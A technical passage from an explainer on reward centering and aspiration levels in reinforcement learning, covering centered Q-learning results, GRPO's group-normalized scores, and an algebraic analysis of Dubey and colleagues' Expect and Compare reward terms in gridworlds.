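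Centering matched or beat ordinary Q-learning at every discount factor. The ordinary learner got worse as the discount factor approached 1, while the centered learner kept improving all the way to 1. The centered learner's Q-values also stayed small. For the states it met late in training, the highest Q-value averaged 0.42 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.51 at 0.999, compared with 268 and 1,434 for the ordinary learner. An average of 268 at 0.99 implies a reward of about 2.7 per step, so the ordinary learner's values at 0.999 should have reached about 2,700, but after 80,000 steps they were only a little over half that.

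Naik and colleagues also added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. The centred learner performed about the same each time, but the ordinary learner's results varied a lot. One likely reason is that Q-values start at 0. If every reward is well above 0, the first action the agent tries in a state immediately looks better than the untried ones, so the agent sticks with it. If every reward is well below 0, each action looks worse than the untried ones after the agent tries it, so the agent tries them all.

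The same pattern appeared in three other small tasks, though in one of them (catching falling fruit) the ordinary learner did well even at high discount factors until the rewards were shifted.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) reports a larger test. Yi Wan also co-wrote *Reward Centering*, so this is not an independent replication. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu trained neural networks to control simulated robots in 15 continuing tasks, using four well-known algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) with ten runs each. The table shows gains as percentages of the ordinary algorithm's advantage over random actions, and the medians are calculated from the paper's results for the separate tasks.

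| Algorithm | Mean gain | Median gain | Largest gain | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | 377% | 0% |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | 110% | −0.5% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% | 2,273% | −7% |
| PPO | 9% | 4% | 31% | +1% |

SAC's mean gain is misleading because nearly all of it comes from a swimming robot that none of the algorithms could control properly without help, so the gain of 2,273% is relative to a very poor result. Without that task, SAC's mean gain is 7%. Centering also improved DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, by an average of 11% on six Atari games, though DQN did 2% worse on one of them.

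Even the typical gains may be slightly overstated. Wan and colleagues reported the best setting for each method, but they tried 15 combinations of discount factor and averaging rate with centering and only two discount factors without it. The extra attempts gave centering more chances of a lucky result, which could account for part of a 3% or 4% gain.

It could hardly explain the effect of shifting the rewards. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, adding 100 to every reward cut the performance of the ordinary algorithms by 55% to 96%. With centering, their performance changed by less than 5%.

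Centering helped less with high discount factors than it had in the queue. On a humanoid robot, when the discount factor was raised from 0.99 to 0.999, the ordinary algorithms lost 42% to 75% of their performance and the centered ones lost 3% to 13%. In some tasks without resets, the loss was large for both. Designers who use centering still have to choose the discount factor with some care.

Wan and colleagues also tried the moving average with all four algorithms. It worked surprisingly well even for the off-policy ones, although the method based on prediction errors was better overall. With DDPG on the swimming robot, for example, the moving average reduced performance by 28%, while the prediction-error method raised it by 377%.

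### Constant shifts in tasks that end

Suppose rewards are not discounted, and an agent can either walk a five-step path for a total reward of 4 or quit before the first step and get 0. Walking the path is better. If the designer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, the path is worth 4 − 5 = −1 and quitting is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to quit.

In a continuing task, subtracting a constant from every reward takes the same amount from every policy, because every policy goes on forever. In an episodic task, a policy that takes $T$ steps loses $T$ times the constant, so subtracting favours short episodes and adding favours long ones. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0, and the agent has no reason to go to the goal. If the designer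 added 2 instead, the agent would receive a reward of 1 for every step it spent avoiding the goal.

Potential-based shaping explains the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 1 per step corresponds to a potential of 100 in every state. The theorem for episodic tasks requires the final state to have a potential of 0, so the agent should lose 100 on the step that ends the episode, which is the discounted total it would have lost by continuing forever. Subtracting only the average omits this final penalty, so the agent can reduce its losses by ending the task early. With the penalty, long and short episodes lose the same discounted total.

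Another solution is to turn the episodic task into a continuing one. In many of the robot tasks that Wan and colleagues used, a robot that fell received a penalty of 10, returned to a starting position and carried on. The rewards after the fall still counted, so the robot could not avoid the subtraction of the average reward by falling.

(Subtracting a suitable constant does sometimes help in episodic tasks, as Naik and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't expect it to help in general.)

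### Scoring answers against their group

Training a language model to solve maths problems is an episodic task, since each answer ends. Subtracting an average is still safe in the most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), because the trainer subtracts it once per answer, inside the learning update. The average is therefore a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

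The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The score of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The trainer then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. This saves the expense of a second network that estimates how well the model should do on each question.

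The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, although strictly a baseline must not depend on that answer. With a group of eight, the only effect is to shrink every update by an eighth, because the reward minus the group mean is exactly 7/8 of the reward minus the mean of the other seven. A slightly higher learning rate can undo this.

The division is more controversial. The table gives the scores for a group of eight, with and without it.

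| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Correct / wrong, without division | Correct / wrong, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 2.65 / −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

When all eight answers are correct, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which training programs treat as 0. The model learns nothing from the question, although its absolute reward is as high as it can be. It also learns nothing when all eight answers are wrong.

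In the other two rows, the division triples the scores on the hard question but only doubles them on the medium one, so the hard question gets about 1.5 times as much weight, relative to the medium one, as it would without the division. An easy question with seven correct answers gets the same boost. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias.

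The bias changes the training objective. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Without the division, training raises the average of $p$ over all questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with the division and very large groups, training instead raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$.

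Raising one question from 90% to 100%, for example, adds 0.64 to this total, while raising another from 50% to 75% adds only 0.52. If the model had to choose, the division would favour the first improvement, even though the second produces two and a half times as many more correct answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* derives this distortion for very large groups, but the distortion is milder in practice. With groups of eight answers, the division can favour one question over another by a factor of 1.5 at most. The two totals also don't conflict if the model can learn to answer every question, since both are highest when every $p$ is 1.

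Scores can be inaccurate even without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, a correct answer is 0.99 better than the model's average. But a group of eight that contains a correct answer has a mean of at least 0.125, so that answer's score is at most 0.875. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this effect without removing it. The effect appears only in groups with both correct and wrong answers. The undivided scores still point in the right direction when averaged over all groups, including those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which teach the model nothing.

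### Which variant trains better

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation. It also stops dividing each answer's update by the answer's length. Dividing by length softens the penalty for long wrong answers, which encourages the model to ramble when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO gives shorter answers while maintaining accuracy. Since Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, and the second targets answer length, this result is only weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

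*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case for keeping the division, arguing that the division acts as a sensible step size. For the earlier agent with a single number $\theta$ and success probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. The expected update on the hard question is therefore 25 times smaller than on the medium one without the division, but only 5 times smaller with it. Larger steps are safe here because the slope also changes slowly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The paper proves that the division can speed up convergence, under strong assumptions such as a simplified model and exact gradients.

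Their experiments with a small model support the argument. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on school maths problems, three times per method. It reached 87.1% on the harder problems with the division and 84.2% without it. On a second set of problems, the figures were 58.3% and 54.1%. They used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so the comparison did not favour the division. The gap appeared midway through training, when the model had mastered some questions but not others.

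When Ge and colleagues divided all scores in a batch by the same number, the model reached 85.3% and 55.7%, so more than a third of the full improvement was unrelated to difficulty.

The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it. Each score varied by about 0.6 points between runs. The model could already solve 68% of these questions before training, so few remained for the division to reweight. After training on harder questions, scores on new problems were about 6 points higher with the division, but this result comes from a single run.

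Other comparisons are smaller, and their results are mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, so its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that dropping the division raised scores for expressing uncertainty by 0.06 on average. Some papers now leave the division out by default, including *Sample What You Say* (2026), which followed Liu and colleagues.

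For a single reward of 0 or 1, the evidence doesn't consistently favour either variant, and the choice seems to matter most for small models with questions of very mixed difficulty. The choice can matter much more with other kinds of reward. *GDPO* (2026) describes a model that learned to call software tools and received one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Its average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. But averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it.

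Dividing by the standard deviation does the most damage when the size of a difference in reward matters. In a group of two, it turns the scores into 1 and −1 whether the rewards were 101 and 100 or 200 and 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With these rewards, the division shifted the mix of answers that training settled on by up to 0.19 in probability. On opinion-survey questions, the division made little difference with groups of two and gave slightly worse results with groups of four.

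Ge and colleagues also found a way to keep the larger steps without changing the goal. Their variant picks each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation and then divides by that standard deviation. A question that gets three times the weight comes up a third as often, so the two effects cancel and the average update points towards more correct answers overall. The variant also wastes little time on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. With the larger model it reached 87.1%, one point more than training without the division, though they measured this on the training questions.

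## Rewards built from expectations and aspirations

An agent can measure its average reward as it learns, but someone has to choose its aspiration level. In the main simulation study of whether relative reward helps a learner, Dubey and colleagues built both aspiration levels and learned expectations into the reward. In tasks that stayed the same throughout the agent's life, a well-chosen aspiration level helped a great deal. The expectation added little unless the agent also had an aspiration level.

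### The reward function

Their agent is an ordinary Q-learner with epsilon-greedy choice, a discount factor of 0.99 and Q-values that start at 0. Only its subjective reward is unusual:

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the objective reward, $\rho$ is the aspiration level, and each weight is between 0 and 1. Dubey and colleagues call the three terms Objective, Expect and Compare. The agent uses $f$ wherever an ordinary Q-learner would use $r$. For example, if all three weights are 1 and the aspiration level is 0.9, an agent that gets no objective reward for an action with a Q-value of 0.5 has a subjective reward of 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 = −1.4.

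Compare subtracts the same constant at every step. Expect subtracts the chosen action's Q-value from the reward before the update subtracts it again, like the second of the three agents with two levers. Unlike the reward prediction error, Expect leaves out the value of the next state, so it compares the reward for one step, $r$, with a Q-value that covers all future rewards. An ordinary Q-learner that stays on food worth 1 per step ends up with a Q-value of 100, which would make the Expect term 1 − 100 = −99. In practice the subtraction keeps the Q-values from climbing so high, but Dubey and colleagues note that the term still ends up negative in many environments.

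### The gridworlds and the search

The environment is a seven-by-seven grid with walls that agents can pass only through gaps. Each agent starts in the bottom left and can move in four directions or stay where it is, but one action in ten is replaced by one of the others. The food is in one of four squares in the top right and gives a reward of 1 per step. Two squares hold poison, which gives a reward of -1 per step. Two more are sinkholes, which give no reward and have a 95% chance of holding the agent at each step, so getting out takes about 20 steps. The best policy reaches the food in 12 steps on average.

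Dubey and colleagues used this grid in two ways. In one-time learning, the agent lives for 2,500 steps and can stay on the food once it has found it. In lifetime learning, it lives for 12,500 steps, and every visit to the food sends it to a random square, so it has to learn how to reach the food from any square.

To choose the reward, they followed the method of Singh and colleagues. They tried 1,330 combinations of weights and about 20 aspiration levels, and also tuned the learning and exploration rates. They scored each agent by its objective reward in 100 randomly generated environments and reported the best agent in each of seven categories, defined by which of the three weights were above zero. The table gives mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

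| Terms in the subjective reward | One-time learning | Lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,322 (645) | 383 (185) |
| Expect | 1,447 (589) | 385 (215) |
| Compare | 2,097 (219) | 772 (180) |
| Objective and Expect | 1,322 (734) | – |
| Objective and Compare | 2,095 (220) | 764 (169) |
| Expect and Compare | 2,067 (243) | 757 (179) |
| All three | 2,067 (243) | 752 (206) |

The Compare agent scored 59% more than the Objective agent in one-time learning and twice as much in lifetime learning, where it reached the food about once every 16 steps instead of every 33. In one-time learning, its scores also varied much less. The Objective agent's standard deviation was about half its mean, presumably because its score depended so much on how early it happened to find the food.

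The Expect term alone added little. In lifetime learning it made no visible difference. In one-time learning the Expect agent scored 126 more than the Objective agent, but with 100 environments the standard error of that difference is about 87 if the two sets of runs are independent, so chance could easily account for it. The fourth row of the table is further evidence of noise. Adding the Objective term to Expect just multiplies all the Q-values by a constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the best agents in these two categories should have scored the same, but their scores differ by 125.

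Dubey and colleagues used the same 100 environments to pick the winners and to report their scores, which favors lucky candidates. But this can't explain the Compare agent's lead. The category with all three terms had 100 times as many candidates, and therefore many more chances of a lucky one, yet its winner did slightly worse than the Compare agent.

### A second implementation

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) tested the same reward function in a grid of the same size with food but no poison or sinkholes. In each of 300 environments, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and could stay on the food. The best Objective agent scored 1,859, the best Expect agent 1,973 and the best Compare agent 2,272. An agent with both Expect and Compare scored 2,291.

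The agents rank in the same order as in the one-time results of Dubey and colleagues, except for the last agent's narrow lead, but the gaps are smaller. Compare beats Objective by 22% instead of 59%. This may be partly because the grid had fewer hazards. The best Objective agent also took random actions 10% of the time, compared with 1% in the original experiment, so it may have found the food sooner.

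With three times as many environments, the advantage of Expect over Objective is about four standard errors, so it is probably real. It is still only 6%. (Adding the Objective term to Expect left the mean and the standard deviation exactly the same, as it should.)

### Why an aspiration level makes an agent explore

Dubey and colleagues use a row of four states to explain why the Compare agent succeeds. The agent starts in the first state and can go left, go right or stay. The food is in the fourth state, and the other three give no reward. The aspiration level is 0.95 and the learning rate is 0.1.

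Suppose the agent's first action is to stay where it is. Its subjective reward is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and the Q-value of staying drops to −0.095. The untried actions still have Q-values of 0, so it tries one of those next. Soon every action in the first state has a negative Q-value, while the Q-values in the second state are still 0. The same thing happens in the second and third states. When the agent reaches the food, its subjective reward is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which is small but is the only positive reward in the row. Once the agent has tried staying on the food, it has a reason to keep staying there.

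The Objective agent gets 0 for every action until it finds the food, so all its Q-values stay at 0. From the second state, it is as likely to move back to the first as on to the third. An agent that picks among the three actions at random takes 18 steps on average to reach the food, counting bumps into the end of the row as steps, although the shortest path takes three. The delay is worse in a larger space because the time a random walk takes grows roughly with the square of the distance.

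The Expect agent has the same problem. Before it finds the food, its reward and its Q-value are both 0 for every harmless action, so the difference between them is 0 and the Expect term gives the agent no incentive to go anywhere new. This is the main reason the term does so little by itself in these tasks.

In the seven-by-seven grid, the Compare agent spent far less time than the other two on squares without food, as this explanation predicts.

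Petrowski and Gašić accidentally tested this explanation when they added a fourth term, a penalty for "pain", which was their main interest. The agent infers how likely it is to be in pain from whether the rest of its subjective reward is negative. In a grid without poison, the rest is never negative for an agent that has only the Objective term and the penalty. By their formulas, this agent's belief that it is in pain settles within a few steps at 0.054 in the "normal" version and 0.78 in the "chronic" version. From then on it subtracts a constant at every step, so it is equivalent to a Compare agent. With the weights that worked best, the constants correspond to aspiration levels of 0.54 and 0.78. These agents scored 2,280 and 2,266, almost the same as the Compare agent's 2,272. Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic version resembles a fixed aspiration level.

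Wiewiora's equivalence implies that an aspiration level works like starting all the Q-values too high. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In a small maze with a single reward in the far corner, they found that a Q-learner with an aspiration level learned faster than either one that relied on epsilon-greedy choice or one with a bonus for rarely tried actions.

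In their main gridworld experiments, Dubey and colleagues compared their agents with a Q-learner that explored at random, without an exploration bonus. They acknowledge that such a learner does poorly when rewards are sparse. These results therefore show that an aspiration level is much better than no directed exploration, but not that it is better than other ways of directing exploration. Dubey and colleagues themselves see comparison as a complement to curiosity-based methods. Their separate lever experiments do include an agent that explores more systematically. They also ran a supplementary test against high starting Q-values and concluded that comparison can't be reduced to them. That is puzzling, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an aspiration level of 0.9 should lead to the same choices as starting every Q-value at 90.

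### Setting the aspiration level

The Compare agent's performance in lifetime learning fell when its aspiration level was either too high or too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, for example, gets a subjective reward of 0.1 on every empty square, so it keeps doing the first harmless thing it tries and will probably never find the food. An agent with a very high aspiration level gets such low subjective rewards everywhere that its estimates become very negative, even along the route to the food, so it can take a long time to learn which squares are worth visiting.

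*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) describes similar failures in a different kind of learner with aspirations. According to the paper, the learner explores more randomly the further its aspiration level is above all the action values, and stops exploring once any action value exceeds that level.

The best aspiration level was 0.9 in one-time learning and 0.05 in lifetime learning, although the food was worth 1 in both. The average reward explains most of this difference, because the best level in each task was close to what the agent earned per step. Dividing the Compare agent's scores by the length of its life gives 0.84 per step in one-time learning, where the agent can stay on the food, and 0.06 in lifetime learning, where it has to walk back each time.

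When an agent's Q-values start at 0, an aspiration level near the average reward of a good policy lets the agent reject mediocre routines and settle into a good one. If the level is well above what even the best policy can earn, all the estimates fall below 0 and keep falling, so the agent goes on trying unfamiliar actions long after it has found a good routine. If the level is well below that average, the estimates for a mediocre routine rise above 0 and the agent stops looking for a better one.

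The aspiration level does not always have to be precise. In Petrowski and Gašić's one-time task, a level of 0.7 and a combination of weights equivalent to a level of 0.83 gave identical scores. Food that gives a reward of 1 at every step is easy to tell apart from squares that give 0, so many levels between 0 and 1 work.

The designer still has to know roughly how much reward the task gives. Dubey and colleagues chose their aspiration levels by running agents through the task repeatedly and keeping the level that scored best, which gave their agents the benefit of knowledge that the Objective agent never had. The aspiration level is like the thirst penalty of Singh and colleagues in this respect. A designer who can't run such a search on a new task could easily set the level at 0.9 when 0.05 was right.

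### Learning to avoid the food

In a larger grid, even the best fixed aspiration level caused problems. Dubey and colleagues repeated the lifetime task on a thirteen by thirteen grid, which doubled the distance to the food and had four poison squares and four sinkholes. The agents without a Compare term did very badly. The Compare agent averaged 103 visits' worth of reward in 12,500 steps (with a standard deviation of 40), the agent with both Expect and Compare averaged 130 (43), and the agent with all three terms averaged 134 (48). The gap between the first two averages is more than four standard errors, so the Expect term clearly helped in this task.

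To find out why, Dubey and colleagues removed the hazards and sent the agent back to its starting square after every visit to the food. The Compare agent now scored 132 and the agent with all three terms scored 153. (They report 145 for the agent with Expect and Compare, but they print the same mean and standard deviation for another agent that they say did better. One of the two entries must be a misprint.) None of these agents was close to perfect, since the best route takes about 24 steps and an agent that knew it from the start could have eaten roughly 500 times.

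The Compare agent spent more time on some of the squares neighbouring the food than on the food itself. In one run, its policy for the square immediately to the left of the food was a three-step detour, when a single step to the right would have done. The problem developed late. After 6,000 steps, the Compare agent and the agent with both terms had visited much the same squares, but by step 8,000 the Compare agent had started to stay near the food without eating.

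Dubey and colleagues suggest that the agent developed an aversion to the food because every meal sent it back to the start. The start gave no reward, so each visit fell slightly short of the agent's expectations and further lowered its estimate of the start's value. Eventually the agent avoided the food to avoid returning to the start.

They reproduced this in the row of four states by sending the agent back to the first state whenever it reached the food. They also raised the aspiration level to 0.6, three times the best value for this task. After 20 steps the agent had learned the right action in every state. By step 60 it preferred to go left in the first state and to stay put in the second. By step 100 it was heading for the food again.

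An example with made-up numbers shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose the agent's estimate for the first state has sunk to −1. Stepping onto the food is then worth 1 − 0.6 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.59. If the agent has rarely stayed in the third state, the Q-value of staying there may still be −0.3, so waiting next to the food looks better than eating it. But waiting brings a subjective reward of −0.6 each time, which lowers that Q-value until eating looks better again.

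So the aversion is a mistake in the estimates, and more learning corrects it. Because the task never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it does mean the estimates have to fall a long way before they settle. An agent that goes straight to the food eats every three steps and earns 0.33 per step, far less than its aspiration of 0.6, and its estimate for the first state settles only at about −27. The estimates for the states it visits most fall faster than the others, and the agent avoids those states until the other estimates have fallen too. In a row of four states this takes a few dozen steps, but in a grid of 169 squares it can take much of the agent's lifetime.

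### How the expectation limits the aversion

The Expect term helps because it offsets the aspiration penalty once an estimate has become negative. If the agent's Q-value for an action is −1 and the action pays nothing, then $r - Q(s,a)$ is 0 − (−1) = 1, because the outcome was better than expected. With both weights at 1 and an aspiration level of 0.6, the subjective reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the Q-value falls more slowly.

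Adding the Expect term greatly limits how far the agent's estimates can fall. If an agent stays forever in a state that gives no reward, the Compare term alone drives its estimate of that state towards −0.6/(1 − 0.99) = −60. With an Expect term of weight 1 as well, the estimate falls only to −0.6/(1 − 0.99 + 1), or about −0.59. The estimate for the start therefore never gets low enough to keep the agent away from the food for long. In the row of four states, the agent with both terms kept the right policy throughout, even though its aspiration level was too high.

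Dubey and colleagues also removed much of the aversion by lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life. This suggests that the Expect term helps here mainly by correcting for an aspiration level that has become too high. In the smaller grid, where a fixed level worked well throughout, adding Expect to Compare did not help.

The correction makes the agent short-sighted, the same problem that kept it in the first of the two rooms. These gridworlds don't reveal this because the food is the only square with a positive reward. An agent that gives too little weight to distant rewards still heads for the food, since there is no smaller reward nearby to stop for.

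## What the expectation and aspiration terms change in the learner

An agent with Expect and Compare terms makes the same choice at every step as an ordinary Q-learner with different settings. The Expect term raises the learning rate and lowers the discount factor, and the aspiration level raises the starting Q-values. A few lines of algebra prove this for the kind of agent that Dubey and colleagues studied. The algebra also shows that their comparison never gave the ordinary learner these settings.

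### The Expect term

Write $w$ for the weight of the Expect term and $W$ for the sum of all three weights, and leave out the aspiration level for now. The subjective reward is then $Wr - wQ(s,a)$. Putting this into the prediction error gives

$$\delta = Wr + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - (1+w)\,Q(s,a)$$

and taking the factor $1+w$ outside the brackets turns the update into

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha(1+w)\Big[\tfrac{W}{1+w}\,r + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+w}\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

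This is the ordinary Q-learning update with a learning rate of $\alpha(1+w)$, a discount factor of $\gamma/(1+w)$ and a reward multiplied by $W/(1+w)$. Multiplying the reward scales every Q-value by the same number, so it doesn't change which action the agent ranks first. The agent in the two rooms that subtracted its whole Q-value has $w = 1$, which halves its discount factor.

The table starts from a discount factor of 0.99, the value in all of the gridworld experiments.

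| Weight of Expect | Learning rate multiplied by | Discount factor | Present value of 10, four steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 9.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.495 | 0.60 |

Even a small weight on expectation has a big effect. In the larger grid, the food was about 24 steps away. A reward at that distance keeps 79% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 8% at 0.9. Dubey and colleagues did not test any positive weight below 0.1.

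Increasing the weight on the Objective term doesn't dilute the Expect term, because the discount factor depends only on $w$. A larger Objective weight raises the Q-values, so the Expect term subtracts more.

The Expect term makes the agent learn faster. Suppose the agent stays on food worth 1 per step with a learning rate of 0.1. Each visit reduces the gap between the Q-value and its final level by a fraction $\alpha(1+w-\gamma)$, where $w$ is the weight on the Expect term. Without the term, this fraction is 0.001, and the agent needs about 2,300 visits to close 90% of the gap. With a weight of 1, the fraction is 0.101, and the agent needs only 22. This happens because the term makes the agent more short-sighted, so its Q-values include fewer future rewards and settle sooner. The same effect kept the agent's estimates from falling too far when its aspiration level was too high.

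The higher learning rate can also make the agent overcorrect. In the one-time task, the best Expect agent had a learning rate of 0.9 and a weight of 0.8, which amounts to an ordinary learning rate of 1.62. At this rate, each update overshoots the outcome. If the estimate is 0 and the right answer is 1, the estimate goes to 1.62, then 0.62, then 1.24, alternating above and below 1 as it gets closer. With random outcomes, it never settles. At a learning rate of 1, the estimate equals the latest outcome, so it is as noisy as a single outcome, and at 1.62 it is about twice as noisy.

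### The aspiration level

Now take an agent with only the Compare term, at a weight of 1. Its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r - \rho + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Define a second table of values, $P(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \rho/(1-\gamma)$. Writing the update in terms of $P$ adds $(1-\gamma)\cdot\rho/(1-\gamma) = \rho$ inside the brackets, which cancels the $-\rho$ and leaves

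$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\max_{a'}P(s',a') - P(s,a)\big]$$

So $P$ follows the ordinary Q-learning rule with the objective reward. The aspiration level affects only the starting values of $P$, which are $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ when $Q$ starts at 0. $P$ and $Q$ always differ by the same constant, so they rank the actions identically.

With an aspiration level of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, the optimistic agent's Q-values start at 90. Suppose the learning rate is also 0.9 and each agent's first step takes it to an empty square. The Compare agent gets a subjective reward of −0.9, and its Q-value falls from 0 to −0.81. The optimistic agent gets a reward of 0 and moves to a square whose best action is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 after discounting. This is 0.9 less than its starting estimate, so its Q-value falls from 90 to 89.19. Both agents now prefer any action they haven't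 tried. The Compare agent does so because its reward was reduced and the optimistic agent because its starting value was high, but an observer couldn't tell them apart by their behavior.

If the agent has all three terms, only the fraction $w_3/W$ of the aspiration level counts, where $w_3$ is the weight of Compare. After rescaling its Q-values so that the reward counts at face value again, the agent is an ordinary learner whose estimates start at

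$$\frac{w_3\,\rho/W}{1-\gamma/(1+w)}$$

The numerator is the agent's effective aspiration level. It equals $\rho$ when Compare is used alone, whatever its weight, and $\rho/2$ when Objective and Compare have equal weights.

Wiewiora's theorem already implies this result for the aspiration level, but it doesn't cover the Expect term, which is not a form of potential-based shaping.

### When the equivalence holds

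The proof assumes that the agent stores a separate table entry for each state and action. In a neural network, the aspiration level still amounts to adding a fixed number to the output, but that number has to stay outside the part that learns. Rescaling the rewards is riskier in a network than in a table, because the network's weights don't simply grow in proportion. A network that lowers its estimate for one square also tends to lower its estimates for similar squares, so the agent may avoid squares it has never visited.

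The task must also have no final state, because subtracting a constant from the reward favours short episodes in a task that ends. The gridworlds meet this condition because each agent has a single uninterrupted lifetime, in which a jump to another square counts as an ordinary step.

Finally, the agent's choices must not depend on the scale of its Q-values. Epsilon-greedy choice meets this condition. Softmax, the common alternative, violates it because it chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 2, softmax takes the better one 88% of the time, and halving the Q-values reduces this to 73%. The designer would have to adjust the randomness of choice to compensate. Some of the agents that Dubey and colleagues put in a changing environment also violate the condition, because their learning rate grew with the size of the prediction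 error. Most agents with Petrowski and Gašić's pain penalty violate it too, because the penalty depends on whether the rest of the subjective reward is negative.

Changing the aspiration level during the agent's life has an effect that no choice of starting values can reproduce. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the level by 0.1 is like suddenly adding 10 to every estimate of an ordinary learner.

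### Comparison with the published results

Dubey and colleagues calculated the Q-values that three agents reach if they stay on the food forever, with an aspiration level of 0.95. The Objective agent reaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the Compare agent reaches 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, and the agent with both Expect and Compare reaches 1.04. This last agent's subjective reward on its first visit is 1.05, which implies that both weights are 1. By the algebra above, it is equivalent to an ordinary learner with a discount factor of 0.495 and a reward of 1.05/2 = 0.525 per step, so its Q-value is 0.525/(1 − 0.495) ≈ 1.04.

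A choice between levers is another check. No state follows a pull, so the discount factor has no role, and the Expect term can change only the learning rate and should make little difference. Dubey and colleagues found that the Expect agent performed much like the Objective agent in their lever experiments, and they left the Expect agent out of the results.

The algebra also explains why the best Expect agent of Petrowski and Gašić scored the same with and without an Objective term. The match recurred in their changing environment, where both agents scored 2,371.0 with a standard deviation of 613.3. In each pair, the Expect weight, the learning rate and the exploration rate were the same, and the Objective weight was 0 for one agent and 0.5 for the other. (Such an exact match over 300 environments also suggests that the two agents faced the same environments and the same random draws.)

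The next table shows Dubey and colleagues' winning agents rewritten as ordinary Q-learners, with Q-values rescaled so that food is worth 1 per step.

| Task and terms | Learning rate | Discount factor | Starting Q-value | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time, small grid: Objective | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 | 1,322 |
| Expect | 1.62 | 0.55 | 0 | 1,447 |
| Objective and Expect | 1.8 | 0.495 | 0 | 1,322 |
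| Compare | 0.9 | 0.99 | 90 | 2,097 |
| Objective and Compare | 0.9 | 0.99 | 45 | 2,095 |
| Expect and Compare | 0.99 | 0.90 | 8 | 2,067 |
| All three | 1.26 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 2,067 |
| Lifetime, large grid: Compare | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 103 |
| Expect and Compare | 1.12 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 130 |
| All three | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.003 | 134 |

In the one-time task, the starting value accounts for nearly all of the difference in the agents' scores. The three agents that start at 0 score between 1,322 and 1,447, and the four that start higher score between 2,067 and 2,097. Scores hardly depend on how far above 0 an agent starts, or on the large differences in discount factor and learning rate.

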